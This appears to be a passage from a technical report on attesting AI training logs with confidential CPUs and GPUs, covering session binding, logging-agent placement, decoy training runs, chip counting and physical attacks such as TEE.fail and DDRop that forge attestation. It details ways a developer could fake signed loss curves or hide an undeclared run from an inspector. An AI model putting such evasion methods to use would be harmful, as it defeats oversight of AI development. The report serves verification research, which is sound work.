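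Researchers are working on ways to attest what a GPU runs. In *SoK*, a survey presented in February 2026, Wang, Huang and colleagues discuss systems that check each command sent to an accelerator. They argue that this is inadequate for AI, because a model's layers depend on one another and a hostile host could reorder, insert or change operations while each command still passed. They propose *task attestation*, which would protect both the programs and the order in which the accelerator runs them. Their proposal builds on a system for Huawei's chips. *WarpGuard* (2026) traces a GPU program as it runs, in small groups of threads, and links each piece of GPU work to the line of CPU code that requested it. The prototype is aimed at embedded devices, and the paper's conclusion describes the joint attestation of CPU and GPU execution as "an underexplored area". Either approach could eventually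 give an inspector more information about the program behind a loss value, but neither is part of the report that an H100 signs today.

### How a loss reaches the logging agent

For now, the signature on a loss has to come from the CPU side. In the design with a run key, the CPU's quote covers the software in the confidential VM, including the logging agent that signs the losses. The GPU only has to supply the correct loss values.

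When NVIDIA's driver starts inside the VM, it negotiates a shared secret with the GSP, and the two derive 44 keys from it. Of these, 32 belong to the eight copy engines, which move data into and out of the GPU. After the GPU computes the loss of 2.31 at step 4,000, the loss would travel as follows, according to Gu and colleagues.

1. A copy engine encrypts the loss and adds a keyed checksum, called an authentication tag.
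2. It places the result in a staging buffer, an area of ordinary memory that the host can read and change.
3. Software in the VM copies the encrypted loss into protected memory, checks the tag and decrypts the number.
4. The training program passes the number to the logging agent, which adds it to the hash chain.

If the host changes any part of the encrypted loss, the tag will no longer match. The host also can't save the encrypted loss from step 3,900 and deliver it again at step 4,000, because each channel's encryption uses a counter that goes up with every message.

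Gu and colleagues could not confirm all of this for CUDA, the NVIDIA software through which training programs use the GPU, because it is closed source. They saw CUDA fetch the copy engines' keys and inferred how it uses them. They also found weaker protection on some other paths. For example, the driver encrypts its commands to the GSP but not their headers, so a hostile host can read and change the headers and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop commands. When they scanned the GPU's control registers from the host, confidential mode hid nearly all of them, but 1,042 locations still returned values. NVIDIA has not published what most of its registers do.

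These findings warrant caution, but they are far from an attack that changes a loss of 2.31 to 1.95. The driver is a more serious concern for training metrics because it runs inside the VM and sets up the keys. A modified driver could let a false loss through while the GPU's report stayed correct.

### Two reports with nothing to connect them

The inspector gets a CPU quote for the VM and an attestation report for the GPU, but the GPU's report does not identify the VM.

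Suppose a developer runs a confidential VM on server A and has another GPU in server B. The inspector sends a nonce, and the developer returns a quote from server A's CPU and a report from server B's GPU. Both chips are genuine, both signatures are valid, and both documents contain the right nonce, because a GPU will sign any nonce it receives. The inspector has no way to tell from the documents that the GPU in server B has never exchanged any data with the VM. (This is more than a theoretical worry: in an attack called TEE.fail, researchers used a relayed report to impersonate a GPU, as *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* describes.)

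CPU quotes have a similar weakness. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) points out that a confidential VM's quote shows what code is running but not where, so an attacker can combine valid evidence from different machines. The paper proposes binding the VM's quote to evidence from a TPM in the physical server, which could help an inspector establish which server the VM is on. But the binding is meant to show that the server is in a trusted data centre, where nobody would tamper with the hardware, and a developer's own data centre may not qualify.

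In normal use, the driver sets up an encrypted session that connects the VM to its GPU. An inspector who knows that the VM contains an honest driver and honest attestation software can infer that this software requested the report from the GPU it was actually using. That inference depends on the CPU's quote and on what the quote measures.

### PAL\*M's argument that the session is enough

PAL\*M relies on this session. Chantasantitam and colleagues argue that the GPU's report shows the VM is starting with a genuine GPU in confidential mode, and that the session keys tie every later exchange to the same GPU. PAL\*M also includes the GPU's evidence in the measurements covered by the CPU's quote, which ties the VM's quote to a particular GPU report.

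The argument works well against a host that interferes from outside the VM. If the host redirects the VM's traffic to a different GPU at step 4,000, the new GPU won't have the session keys, and its messages will fail their checks. If the host places a fake GPU between the VM and a real one, the fake can pass along the real GPU's report but can't read or change the encrypted losses, provided the driver has checked that it is exchanging keys with the same GPU that signs the report.

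PAL\*M's formal proof treats the VM and the GPU as a single trusted unit, so it does not verify the connection between them. It assumes that they exchanged keys before the VM launched, on the grounds that a GPU cannot start in confidential mode otherwise. The proof does not model a host that reassigns the GPU to another VM, and the paper excludes physical GPU swaps from the attacks it considers.

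The assumption about timing is hard to reconcile with Gu and colleagues' finding that the driver inside the VM opens the session, because a driver cannot run until its VM has launched. In NVIDIA's white paper on the H100, the VM also sets up the session, attests the GPU and then begins running code. So the CPU's launch measurements cannot include the session. At best, they can show that the VM started with software that will set up the session properly.

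A GPU attestation report combined with CPU-side measurements might be enough to trust the reported training metrics, but only if the CPU-side measurements include the driver. Some confidential VMs measure their firmware and kernel, then load the driver from an unmeasured disk. A developer could put a modified driver on that disk. The driver would open a session with a real GPU and fetch a valid report, then multiply every loss by 0.9 before the training program received it. An inspector would still see correct measurements from the CPU and GPU.

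When a GPU is reassigned, SEC2 can trigger a reset that deletes the session keys and wipes the GPU's memory before that memory becomes visible to the host. The original VM therefore can't continue its old session. But its software might open a new session, perhaps with a different GPU, and continue without requesting a new report. An inspector should require the logging agent to stop signing until the VM has attested the GPU again, and to record the new report in the log.

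Under these conditions, PAL\*M's argument is convincing. The session can connect an attested VM to an attested GPU, provided the inspector has checked the software at the VM's end. It would be better if the inspector could verify the connection directly from the two reports.

### Combined attestation, and a test on Google Cloud

Several companies now offer to check the CPU and GPU together. With Intel's service, software in the confidential VM collects a CPU quote and attestation reports from up to eight GPUs, then sends them in one request. Intel checks the quote and normally forwards the GPU reports to NVIDIA's attestation service. NVIDIA returns a signed result, which Intel includes in its own signed result with the CPU's measurements. An inspector has one document to check, with an overall pass or fail for the GPUs and separate details for each. If NVIDIA's service is unavailable, Intel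 issues no result.

*C8s* (2026), a design for running containers in clusters of confidential VMs, similarly puts GPU evidence in a combined report for each machine. It treats the CPU as the basis for trusting the GPU, because the GPU's confidential mode works only with a CPU that supports confidential computing.

Combining the documents makes them easier to check, but it doesn't link them to each other. In Intel's sample result, both GPUs have the same nonce, which shows that they answered the same request. According to Intel's documentation, the GPU can be on a remote server as long as its driver is there too, so the combined result could contain a valid quote and a valid GPU report from different machines.

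CENSUS tried Intel's combined method in early 2025 on preview versions of Google Cloud servers with Intel TDX and H100s. The method did not work because of compatibility problems, so the testers connected the two checks by hand.

1. An outside client, in the inspector's position, sends a nonce to a server program in the confidential VM.
2. The program creates a key pair and a certificate. It requests a CPU quote that contains the nonce and a hash of the certificate.
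3. The client checks the quote's signature and measurements, then compares the certificate with the hash.
4. The client opens an encrypted connection using that certificate, so it knows that the VM in the quote is at the other end.
5. The program checks that the GPU is in confidential mode, is not in development mode and is ready for work. It then generates a second nonce and has the GPU attested.
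6. The program returns the GPU's result over the encrypted connection, and the client checks it with NVIDIA's service.

The client knows that the GPU's result came through the attested VM, which is an improvement over receiving two unrelated files. But the result contains nothing about the VM, so the client has to trust that the program attested the GPU that the VM will use. The client also relies on the program for proof that the GPU's report is recent, because the program chose the second nonce. An inspector could easily improve on this by supplying both nonces. For training logs, the developer could replace the certificate with the public half of the run key.

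The basic attestation steps worked as expected, but CENSUS had several problems with the CPU-side reference values. It could reproduce the measurement of Google's VM firmware with a Google tool, but Google had not published the source code. Outsiders had no way to build Intel's TDX module and confirm its measurement. An inspector can check that these measurements match the companies' values, but must trust that the software behind them is sound. CENSUS also found a bug in Intel's attestation service, which it considered accidental, and advises clients to compare the service's result with the original quote. A GPU driver newer than the one in NVIDIA's guide crashed the VM, which suggests that requiring the latest version could cause practical problems for inspections.

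Some of these problems may no longer exist. By June 2026, Intel's documentation listed combined attestation as available on customers' own hardware and with some cloud providers.

### Other accelerators

NVIDIA currently offers the clearest path to attested training metrics, because few other companies have built complete attestation into their accelerators. Wang and colleagues surveyed 44 devices that researchers had used in designs for protected accelerators and found that 34 had no attestation. Only Huawei, Graphcore and NVIDIA had deployed complete systems on particular chips. The survey includes many older and consumer devices, so it is a poor guide to the newest data-centre chips, but it shows that attestation reached accelerators only recently.

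| Accelerator | What the sources describe |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA Blackwell | Confidential mode and attestation are available. Intel's service supports the B200. |
| NVIDIA Vera Rubin | In May 2026, Red Hat listed confidential computing on Rubin as a future feature. |
| AMD Instinct | Wang and colleagues report that AMD plans to put Caliptra, an open-source root of trust, in future GPUs. The AMD devices in their survey are two Radeon graphics cards. |
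| Google TPUs | The survey covers only the old TPU v1 and v3, which researchers simulated, and lists no attestation for them. |
| AWS Trainium | The survey does not include it. AWS's TPM-based attestation covers the software that a server boots, which is different from attesting the accelerator. |

NVIDIA's release notes for its 580 driver series describe the B200's confidential mode as generally available with one GPU per VM. The GPU and the VM exchange encrypted data through a staging buffer, as on the H100. Like an H100 report, Intel's sample result from Blackwell chips has no field for the program or its output. Moving to Blackwell therefore gives an inspector no better evidence about training metrics.

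AMD plans to use Caliptra, an open-source root of trust. Outsiders can read its design, which they can't do with NVIDIA's root of trust. They would still need a way to confirm that the finished chip matches the design, and including Caliptra wouldn't by itself mean that the chip attested its workload.

There is too little evidence to say whether current TPUs and Trainium chips can attest themselves. An inspector should ask Google and AWS for their equivalents of NVIDIA's 64 records and reference values before relying on a signed log from either company. This matters more for these chips than for most because each company both designs the accelerator and runs the cloud that offers it. If the company also trains its own models there, the developer under inspection would supply the root of trust.

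### A report that identifies the session

The most useful change would be a new field in the GPU's report containing a hash of the handshake that opened its current session. The VM could compute the same hash from its own record of the handshake and include it in the CPU's quote. An inspector would accept the report and quote only if the hashes matched. The example below is hypothetical, with shortened hashes.

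| GPU report the developer presents | Session hash in the CPU's quote | Session hash in the GPU's report | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the GPU that the VM is using | c47e | c47e | Accept |
| From a GPU in another server | c47e | 1b92 | Reject |

The GPU would have to fill in this field from its own record of the session. If the requester could supply the value, as with the nonce, the developer could ask the other server's GPU to sign c47e. The inspector could also detect a reset, because the next session would have a different hash. If the logging agent recorded each new hash, the inspector would know where in a loss curve the VM had reconnected to a GPU.

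*EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard format, developed by Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, for combined attestation results. An optional entry records whether all the components are "provably bound to each other" as true, false or unknown. Matching session hashes would give a verifier good grounds to answer "true". An inspector of training logs should make the entry mandatory and reject "unknown".

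The draft also assumes that the set of GPUs stays the same after the VM starts, and that the result describes the system only when the evidence was collected. That is reasonable for its main purpose, which is deciding whether to release a secret key to a VM. A training run may last for months, so its inspector would need fresh evidence at intervals and after every restart. (The draft further assumes that GPUs do not share confidential data directly with one another, which would rule out the usual way of training a large model.)

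*Trusted I/O* may offer another solution. This set of features would let a GPU read and write a confidential VM's protected memory without a staging buffer. According to Gu and colleagues, trusted software on the CPU side would verify the GPU's identity and measurements before the VM accepted it, and the hardware would control which devices could access the VM's memory. If the CPU's quote also listed the accepted GPUs, the inspector would no longer have to rely on the driver alone to connect the two. In February 2026, Linux gained initial support for encrypting the link and authenticating devices, but Hopper and Blackwell both still used staging buffers as of NVIDIA's 590 driver.

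A session hash seems easier to add because both sides already take part in the handshake, but only NVIDIA could say whether a firmware update could add support to existing GPUs. The hash would settle the disagreement over PAL\*M's session argument, because the inspector could check the connection instead of assuming it. The inspector would still have to measure the driver, which could change a loss after the GPU had delivered it correctly.

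## Whether a signed metric must come from the run it describes

A developer can present false training metrics even if every chip is genuine, nobody has extracted a key, and the inspector has confirmed that the VM and its GPU are connected. This is possible because ordinary software produces the numbers and passes them to the logging agent. The table lists six kinds of software tampering.

| Tampering | Property it breaks | Measure that catches it |
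|---|---|---|
| The training script gives the agent invented numbers | Truth of the metric | Review of the measured training code, or an agent that calculates the metric itself |
| Code changes after the machine has measured it | Integrity while running | A minimal read-only disk image, and a check on each program as it loads |
| Input data changes between check and use | Match between the data hashed and the data used | Hashing each record as the VM reads it |
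| Records are missing from the log | Completeness | A hash chain with one record per step, published during the run |
| The run restarts from an earlier state | Continuity | A public entry for every restart |
| The host delays or reorders messages | Order and timing | Encrypted, numbered messages and the inspector's own clock |

Invented numbers are the hardest to catch, because nothing about the machine looks wrong. The others have reasonably good technical remedies.

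### Code and data that change after the check

With AMD SEV-SNP, the launch measurement typically covers only the virtual firmware, according to *SoK: A cloudy view on trust relationships of CVMs* (2025). The kernel, GPU driver and training program load later, so the measurements have to be extended to cover them. Even with those measurements, Gloria Z warns, a compromised kernel could modify program files, swap shared libraries or alter configuration files after the VM has started.

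The simplest defence, as on an ordinary server, is a locked-down disk image. Gloria Z describes images that contain only a kernel, a startup program and the application, with no remote login, command shell or package manager. Tinfoil, a company that sells private AI services, also commits to a configuration file in the kernel's command line. A small boot program runs first and enforces the file's requirements. For a training run, the file could fix the batch size, the dataset and how often the agent signs.

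*PS-UIE* (Mao and Chang, 2026) describes a stricter check for VMs that have to load programs as they run. A monitor hashes each program or shared library just before Linux lets it execute, and compares the hash with a signed list of approved software. The list's version number can only go up, so nobody can reinstate an older, more permissive list. The monitor also records its decisions in a log tied to a virtual TPM. In their design, a trusted third party signs the list, and for a training run that could be the inspector.

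Most of the delay occurs when programs start. Under full enforcement, a 4-kilobyte program took 11 per cent longer to start, and a 1-megabyte program took about nine times as long. Even the larger delay would hardly matter in a run that starts its programs once and then trains for weeks.

The gaps in coverage are more serious. PS-UIE checks compiled programs, but a Python training script is a text file that an approved interpreter reads, so it would need a separate check. PS-UIE also blocks code that a program generates in memory while running, which some machine-learning tools rely on for speed. The monitor depends on the VM's kernel to report each program before it runs, and a compromised kernel could skip the report.

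Data can change in the same way, so PAL\*M hashes each record as the VM reads it. Chantasantitam and colleagues point out that Atlas, an earlier system that hashes whole files, lacks this protection. The VM should likewise copy the starting weights into protected memory and then hash the copy.

A developer might also train on extra, undeclared data. Liu and Sharma tested this by adding, removing and substituting text during training while their system replayed a random 1 per cent of the updates. The system detected the changes with near certainty at the amounts that earlier research had found enough to poison a model. A statistical method that looks for traces of the declared data in the model could not reliably detect additions, because the declared data leave traces whether or not the developer also used other data.

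Random checks are more likely to miss smaller changes. At a 1 per cent replay rate, 20 altered steps would escape detection 82 per cent of the time.

### Missing records and repeated runs

A hash chain reveals when a record has been deleted, but not when the training program never sent it. The logging agent should require exactly one record per step and stop signing if a step is missing. The data hashes provide another check, because if they show that the VM read 10,000 batches, the log should contain 10,000 losses.

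Restarts are a general weakness of protected environments. *Chimera* (2026) notes that these environments don't guarantee *state continuity*, which means resuming in the same state after an interruption. The program has to save its state on a disk that the host controls, and the host can return an old copy. In the paper's example, a computer that votes to help a network reach agreement may vote a second time after such a *rollback*. A training run that had reached step 6,000 could likewise resume from step 3,900 with no record in its own memory of the 2,100 steps in between.

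*The Forking Way* (2024) distinguishes rollback from *cloning*, in which the host runs two copies of a program from the same state. Suppose both copies start in state *s*₀, and the host gives one input *i*₁ and the other *i*₂. Their next states are *f*(*s*₀, *i*₁) and *f*(*s*₀, *i*₂), where *f* gives the program's next state from its current state and input.

*s*₁ = *f*(*s*₀, *i*₁) and *s*₁′ = *f*(*s*₀, *i*₂)

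Each copy's history is valid by itself, and neither copy can detect the other. A hardware counter that only goes up can prevent rollback, because an old saved state will have the wrong count, but it doesn't prevent cloning. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (2026) examined 72 applications for Intel's older SGX technology and found 14 vulnerable to cloning.

The public log that records training restarts could accept only one continuation from each saved model unless the developer declares a branch. Developers have honest reasons to return to an earlier saved model, such as a sudden jump in the loss. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) offers a sensible way to allow this by recording an authorised rollback as a new state with a higher count. In a training log, the return to step 3,900 would become a new entry after step 6,000, and the abandoned steps would stay on the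 record.

A developer could also complete ten runs and show the inspector only the best-looking one. Chantasantitam and colleagues consider a similar problem with single answers from a model, and suggest that verifiers publish nonces that expire. An inspector of training runs could issue one nonce per declared run and require the VM to register it publicly before the first training step. Reusing the nonce for a second attempt would create a duplicate public entry.

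### Messages between the CPU and the GPU

The host carries every message between the VM and the GPU, so it can always delay or drop messages. Gu and colleagues investigated what else the host could do to an H100. They intercepted the driver's messages, decoded 1,588 types of management command, and examined the shared memory from the host's side. They found six paths with uneven protection.

| Path | What has protection | What stays exposed |
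|---|---|---|
| Management commands to the GSP | Contents of commands and replies | Headers and queue positions, which might let the host reorder, repeat or skip commands |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | Contents | Timing, which hints at the size of a transfer |
| Reports of memory faults | Contents | A pointer that moves when a new fault arrives |
| Unified memory, which moves data between CPU and GPU automatically | Signed setup commands and encrypted memory operations | Queue entries and completion signals on the setup channel |
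| Memory scrubbing, which erases freed GPU memory | Signatures on the erase commands | The text of the commands, and the completion signals |
| CUDA, which carries training data, weights and results | Unknown in detail | Unknown, because the software is closed source |

On the five paths that Gu and colleagues could examine, the host can't rewrite a message's contents without failing a check, but it can see and sometimes change the metadata around the message. They conclude that the exposed queue positions may partly undermine the integrity of execution. Still, a repeated or missing management command seems more likely to crash a training run than to produce a plausible but false curve.

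The timing leak mainly threatens secrecy. In 4,394 transfers over the lifetime of one VM, those of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, while those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. The host could learn something about a transfer's size but could not change its contents.

Completion signals, which indicate that the GPU has finished a job, are more worrying because the host can alter them on two of the paths. If CUDA had the same weakness, a training program might read the loss before the GPU had delivered it. It would probably find the previous step's encrypted loss, which would fail its check because the message counter had advanced. This conclusion rests on an inference about closed software. Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the metadata as well.

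Delays matter when a claim depends on time. The host can pause a VM for a week and then give it a false date. The inspector can still establish an earliest and latest time for each part of the log. If a quote contains a nonce that the inspector chose on 1 March, the VM produced the quote no earlier than 1 March. If a log entry reached the public log on 8 March, the entry existed by then. The inspector can narrow these ranges by sending new nonces during the run.

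### Where to put the logging agent

None of these protections helps if the training script passes the agent a false number. One response is to move the agent somewhere safer, and there are three obvious places.

If the agent is a library inside the training process, as most logging tools are, it can read the loss directly from the program's memory. But the training script shares that memory, so it could change the agent's records or copy the run key. Liu and Sharma had a similar problem because parts of their checker use the same Python interpreter as the training script, and other code can modify the interpreter's shared state. They added a mechanism that monitors Python code for such changes, but describe it only as "best-effort".

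The agent can instead run as a separate process in the same VM. The operating system keeps the two programs' memory apart, so the training script can't reach the key, and a reviewer can study the agent separately. The VM's kernel remains a risk. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, the kernel can read all of a VM's memory unless the VM uses a feature called privilege levels.

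The third location is a more privileged level within the confidential VM. AMD's processors can divide a VM into four levels, numbered 0 (most privileged) to 3, and check every memory access against the permissions for its level. Software at a less privileged level can't increase its own permissions, so an agent at level 0 could protect its key and log from a compromised kernel at level 1. Mao and Chang put their monitor at level 0. The monitor has about 2,500 lines of code, and another 4,100 lines in the kernel intercept events and send requests.

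| Location of the agent | Who else could alter its log or use its key | Source of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the training process | Any code in the training program, and the kernel | The training program |
| Separate process in the VM | The kernel, and anyone who controls it | The training program |
| More privileged layer of the VM | Only other code in that layer | The training program |

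The privileged layer is the best place for the signing key, but the last column is the same for all three. An agent at level 0 could read the training program's memory instead of waiting for a message, but the memory contains only bytes. The training program's code determines which bytes represent the loss and how the program calculated it.

### From a valid signature to a true number

If the hardware is sound, a valid signature on "step 4,000, loss 2.31" shows that a program with a known hash supplied the number, but not that the program calculated it correctly. A program that reads its losses from a prepared table also has a hash, and that hash will match its reference value every time.

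That leaves two options. Somebody can review the measured training code, or the agent can calculate the loss itself from the weights and the batch. The second option makes the review smaller, but somebody still has to review the agent.

Ge and colleagues have a protected program that holds the official weights and recalculates a sample of the GPU's work. Liu and Sharma provide a way to define what to recalculate. PyTorch and JAX can turn a training step into a self-contained GPU program that takes in the weights, optimiser state and batch, returns the updated weights and optimiser state, and keeps no hidden state between steps. Liu and Sharma's system extracts this program and replays it on the sampled steps. A logging agent could do the same and also calculate the loss, using its own standard loss function instead of the developer's.

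The inspector would then have one fixed program to examine instead of a whole codebase. They would still need to approve the model's architecture, because a model that can see the word it is supposed to predict will have a very low loss without learning much. For a coding agent's reward, the logging agent would have to rerun the tests.

A reviewer of the training code needs to follow the loss from the data to the logging agent, reading every line that could change it. They should also look for anything that depends on the step number, the date or whether the logging agent is present, because the program could use these to behave well only when someone is checking.

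The reviewer reads source code, but the machine measures the finished program, and the two might not match. The best evidence that they do is a *reproducible build*, in which anyone can produce an identical program from the same source. This requires fixing every tool and library in advance, which Gloria Z notes is far from standard practice. A common substitute is a trusted build service that signs a record of what it built.

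Petrie and Aarne suggest some ways to reduce the work. Developers could train through an approved programming interface that blocks prohibited workloads, so reviewers would mostly need to study the interface. Alternatively, developers could make a specific claim about a run, and software would check only that claim. For a loss curve, the claim might be that the standard error function produced every value.

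Recalculation seems more practical for a developer whose code changes every week. Review makes more sense for a small, stable program, and for reward systems where rerunning everything would cost too much. Either method can justify believing the number, but moving the agent to a better location can't.

### A decoy run

An accurate loss value can still come from the wrong run. *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (2026) considers a company that submits honest data about one model while serving its customers another, and compares this to keeping a second set of books. A company could do the same in training by reporting accurate metrics from a decoy run while it trains a different model.

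Suppose a developer must disclose any reinforcement learning that produces autonomous agents. It owns 100 servers with eight GPUs each but declares only 60. For a month, it uses the declared servers for supervised training, in which a model learns to predict text from a fixed dataset. These servers run the approved software in confidential VMs, the signed loss falls from 2.4 to 1.9, and every signed value is correct. On the other 40 servers, the developer uses reinforcement learning to train a copy of the same starting model to act as an autonomous agent.

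| What the inspector checks | Result | Does it expose the hidden run? |
|---|---|---|
| CPU quotes and GPU reports | All valid | No |
| Measured training code | Supervised training only | No |
| Recalculated losses | All match | No |
| Gaps and restarts in the log | None | No |
| Final weights against the released model | Depends on which model the developer releases | Sometimes |
| Logged GPU time against a full count of chips | 40 servers unaccounted for | It exposes the missing computing, but not its purpose |

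All the signatures are valid and all the numbers are true. The developer lies only in stating that it did no other training, and no chip signed that statement. Petrie and Aarne point out more generally that attestation makes records harder to falsify but doesn't prevent a developer from using different software elsewhere.

### What a hash of the final weights adds

PAL\*M's signed training report includes a hash of the finished model. If the developer releases the model from the hidden run, its hash won't match the one in the supervised run's report. An inspector who requires an attested training record for every released model would then detect that the supervised run was a decoy.

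A hash is better evidence than tests of the released model, because it at least ties the model to a particular record. *OVIG* (2026), which proposes auditing training by replaying it, notes that tests of a finished model's behaviour don't by themselves establish that the provider followed the declared training process.

Liu and Sharma's system also rejects a final model whose weights don't appear in the signed record. It uses a compact fingerprint of the weights, so they tested whether an attacker could alter a 100-million-parameter model's answers to certain inputs while preserving both its fingerprint and its normal behaviour. The fingerprint exposed every altered model they report.

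Legitimate changes to a model also alter its hash. For example, developers often quantise a model before release, which compresses it by storing its weights with less precision. PAL\*M can attest this step and link the compressed model to the original. Measurement increased the quantisation time for Llama-3.1-8B from 774 to 813 seconds. Gloria Z warns that a careless hashing scheme could give two quite different models the same hash, for instance if it doesn't specify the order of the weights or takes the hash too early in loading. The inspector should specify the order of the weights and when to take the hash.

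If the model is available only through an online service, the inspector can't hash its file. PAL\*M can attest individual answers or whole conversations, and each signed report includes the model's hash. *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* proposes signing the model's outputs inside a protected environment, so that answers from a hidden model would lack a valid signature. The company could still change an answer after it leaves the protected environment, and to detect this, customers would have to check the signature against the exact text they received.

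The final hash does not help if the developer uses the hidden model only internally. The hidden model could also have written the dataset for the supervised run, since developers often train one model on text written by another. The released model could then acquire some of the hidden model's abilities, and every hash would still match. The inspector therefore also needs a record of where the training data and starting weights came from.

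### Counting the developer's chips

The hidden run in the example would be much harder to conceal from an inspector who knew that the developer had 800 GPUs. Those GPUs provide 576,000 GPU-hours in a 30-day month. The signed logs cover 480 GPUs, or 345,600 GPU-hours, which leaves 230,400 unexplained. The developer would have to produce logs for the other 320 GPUs or show that they were idle. But if the inspector accepts the developer's claim that it has only 480 GPUs, the logs account for all the GPU-hours the inspector expects.

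Gloria Z calls this property *completeness*, meaning an upper limit on the computing that a developer leaves out of its declarations. She lists it among the problems with no settled solution, even for a data centre at a known location. Only a few companies make the chips, so their sales records would be a natural place for an inspector to start. The inspector would also have to count GPUs that the developer rents.

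The count has to cover time as well as chips, because a GPU could spend 20 days on the declared run and 10 on something else. If the host assigned it to another VM in between, the log should contain a new attestation. The inspector can look for those interruptions and compare the declared work with what the GPUs could have done in that time.

Small omissions matter because the 320 undeclared GPUs, at 10¹⁵ operations per second each, could come close to the draft treaty's threshold of 10²⁴ operations within the month. If a developer had 100,000 GPUs, an inspector who missed 320 would still have counted 99.68 per cent of them.

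## Whether the owner of the machine can forge the attestation

A full count of the developer's chips is useful only if the developer can't forge the chips' attestation reports. The inspector relies on each chip to keep its signing key secret and to sign only measurements it took. Chip vendors mostly plan for an attacker who controls a server's software remotely. A developer under inspection has physical access to the server and can open it, replace its firmware and keep trying for months unobserved. In 2025 and 2026, researchers showed that such an attacker can forge attestation on current Intel servers with less than $1,000 of equipment, and on current AMD servers with software alone.

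### What the vendors exclude

The vendors promise some physical protection. According to Rezabek and colleagues, memory encryption under Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protects against someone who removes the memory modules and reads them elsewhere. But both companies exclude *interposers* in their security advisories. These are small circuit boards that sit between the processor and a memory module, where they can watch or alter the traffic.

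Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that these products are supposed to withstand physical access. Many customers do rely on them for that. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, point out that blockchain projects often let anyone with an attested chip join, wherever the chip is. But the vendors exclude physical attacks in writing, so an inspector can't count on them to fix weaknesses to such attacks. For training logs, those exclusions cover the most important case, a developer that owns its servers.

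### A stolen signing key

Chuang and colleagues disclosed the TEE.fail attack in October 2025. They built an interposer for DDR5, the memory in current servers, for under $1,000 using second-hand equipment. An earlier study had estimated that such a setup would cost about $170,000. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system, which a developer already has.

Server CPUs encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, and an observer can learn a secret from the pattern of repeats without breaking the encryption. On a fifth-generation Intel Xeon, the researchers recovered the key on which all TDX attestation from that machine depends. The machine had Intel's fully trusted status, "UpToDate", so an inspector would have seen nothing wrong. Anyone with this key can sign a quote containing any measurements they choose,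 on any computer, without running a confidential VM.

A developer with the stolen key could bypass the quoting enclave in PAL\*M and sign the quote themselves. PAL\*M's formal proof doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't cover physical attacks.

The researchers also passed NVIDIA's attestation with a report from a GPU in a different computer, while their own workload ran without any protection. They didn't need NVIDIA's key, because a GPU's report doesn't identify the VM using the GPU, and they could already forge the CPU's quote. A session hash in both the report and the quote would normally expose a relayed report, but they could copy the hash from the GPU's report into the forged quote.

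On AMD's recent Zen 5 processors, they extracted signing keys from a standard cryptography library inside a confidential VM. This worked despite *ciphertext hiding*, an AMD feature that stops the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted memory. They did not extract AMD's own attestation key, but for a training log the result is nearly as bad, because the run key is also a signing key in a confidential VM's memory.

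Neither vendor has offered a fix. AMD plans no mitigations because it considers physical attacks out of scope, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), and it gave the same answer to an earlier attack in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update could change the memory encryption in existing CPUs. Deterministic encryption was part of a design change that raised the memory a CPU could protect from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. Large models need that capacity, so going back to the older design isn't realistic.

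### An invented curve with valid signatures

Suppose a developer has extracted the attestation key from one server and wants to fake a loss curve for a 10,000-step run that never took place. They generate a run key on a laptop, then write a quote that lists the approved training software, the inspector's nonce and the run key, and sign it with the stolen key. They can then make up the training records in a spreadsheet.

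| Inspector's check | Result |
|---|---|
| Certificates lead back to Intel | Pass |
| Measurements match the reference values | Pass |
| Quote contains the inspector's nonce | Pass |
| Quote names the run key | Pass |
| Hash chain is intact and all 100 signatures verify | Pass |
| Recomputed loss matches at a random step | Fail, because there are no weights to recompute it from |

Signatures made with the stolen key look genuine because they are mathematically valid. Publishing each signed value during the run doesn't help much, since the developer can release invented values at a believable pace. Only evidence that doesn't depend on the key, such as recomputation or a network tap, could expose the false metrics.

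A developer who extracts only the run key must start from a real attested run but can then replace its losses. Liu and Sharma's scheme of changing the key after every record does not stop a developer who takes the first key before step 1, because all the later keys can be computed from it.

An attacker may be able to extract a run key without opening the server. *SKYFALL* describes a software attack in which a hypervisor recovers data that a confidential VM has left in an AMD processor's cache. In tests, the researchers recovered a disk-encryption key. They made this easier by altering the VM's kernel to pause at the right moment, but they say a real attacker could use an existing technique instead. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), AMD lists a microcode fix dated 12 August 2026 and planned to send server makers the matching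 firmware in November.

### Genuine keys and false measurements

A developer doesn't need to extract the attestation key from the chip if they can get the chip to sign a false measurement. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) did this on Intel TDX in *DDRop*, using a board whose parts cost $159, not counting development and assembly. The attacker needs control of the server's software and one visit to install the board, which takes minutes. The rest of the attack is carried out in software.

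The CPU can check that data in memory is properly encrypted, but not that it is the latest version, a guarantee called *freshness*. DDRop exploits this gap with a board that discards selected writes to memory, so the CPU keeps using the old contents. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop was the first attack to alter an up-to-date TDX system instead of only reading from it. DDRop also runs at full speed, whereas TEE.fail's equipment had to slow the memory down, which somebody might notice.

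In the most serious result for training logs, the researchers launched their own VM with software of their choice and overwrote its launch measurement with that of a trusted VM. Intel's TDX module then signed a valid report containing the false measurement. A developer could use this attack to run a program that reads losses from a prepared table while the quote shows the hash of the approved logging agent.

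TDX has an optional, stronger integrity mode, but the researchers explain that it doesn't prevent this forgery. It does block their attacks on other people's VMs, which helps cloud customers but is of little use to an inspector. DDRop also interferes with protected VMs on AMD SEV-SNP, though the researchers report forging the launch measurement only on Intel. De Meulemeester and colleagues told both companies before publishing in September 2026. Since both vendors already exclude interposers from their threat models, an inspector shouldn't plan on a fix for existing servers.

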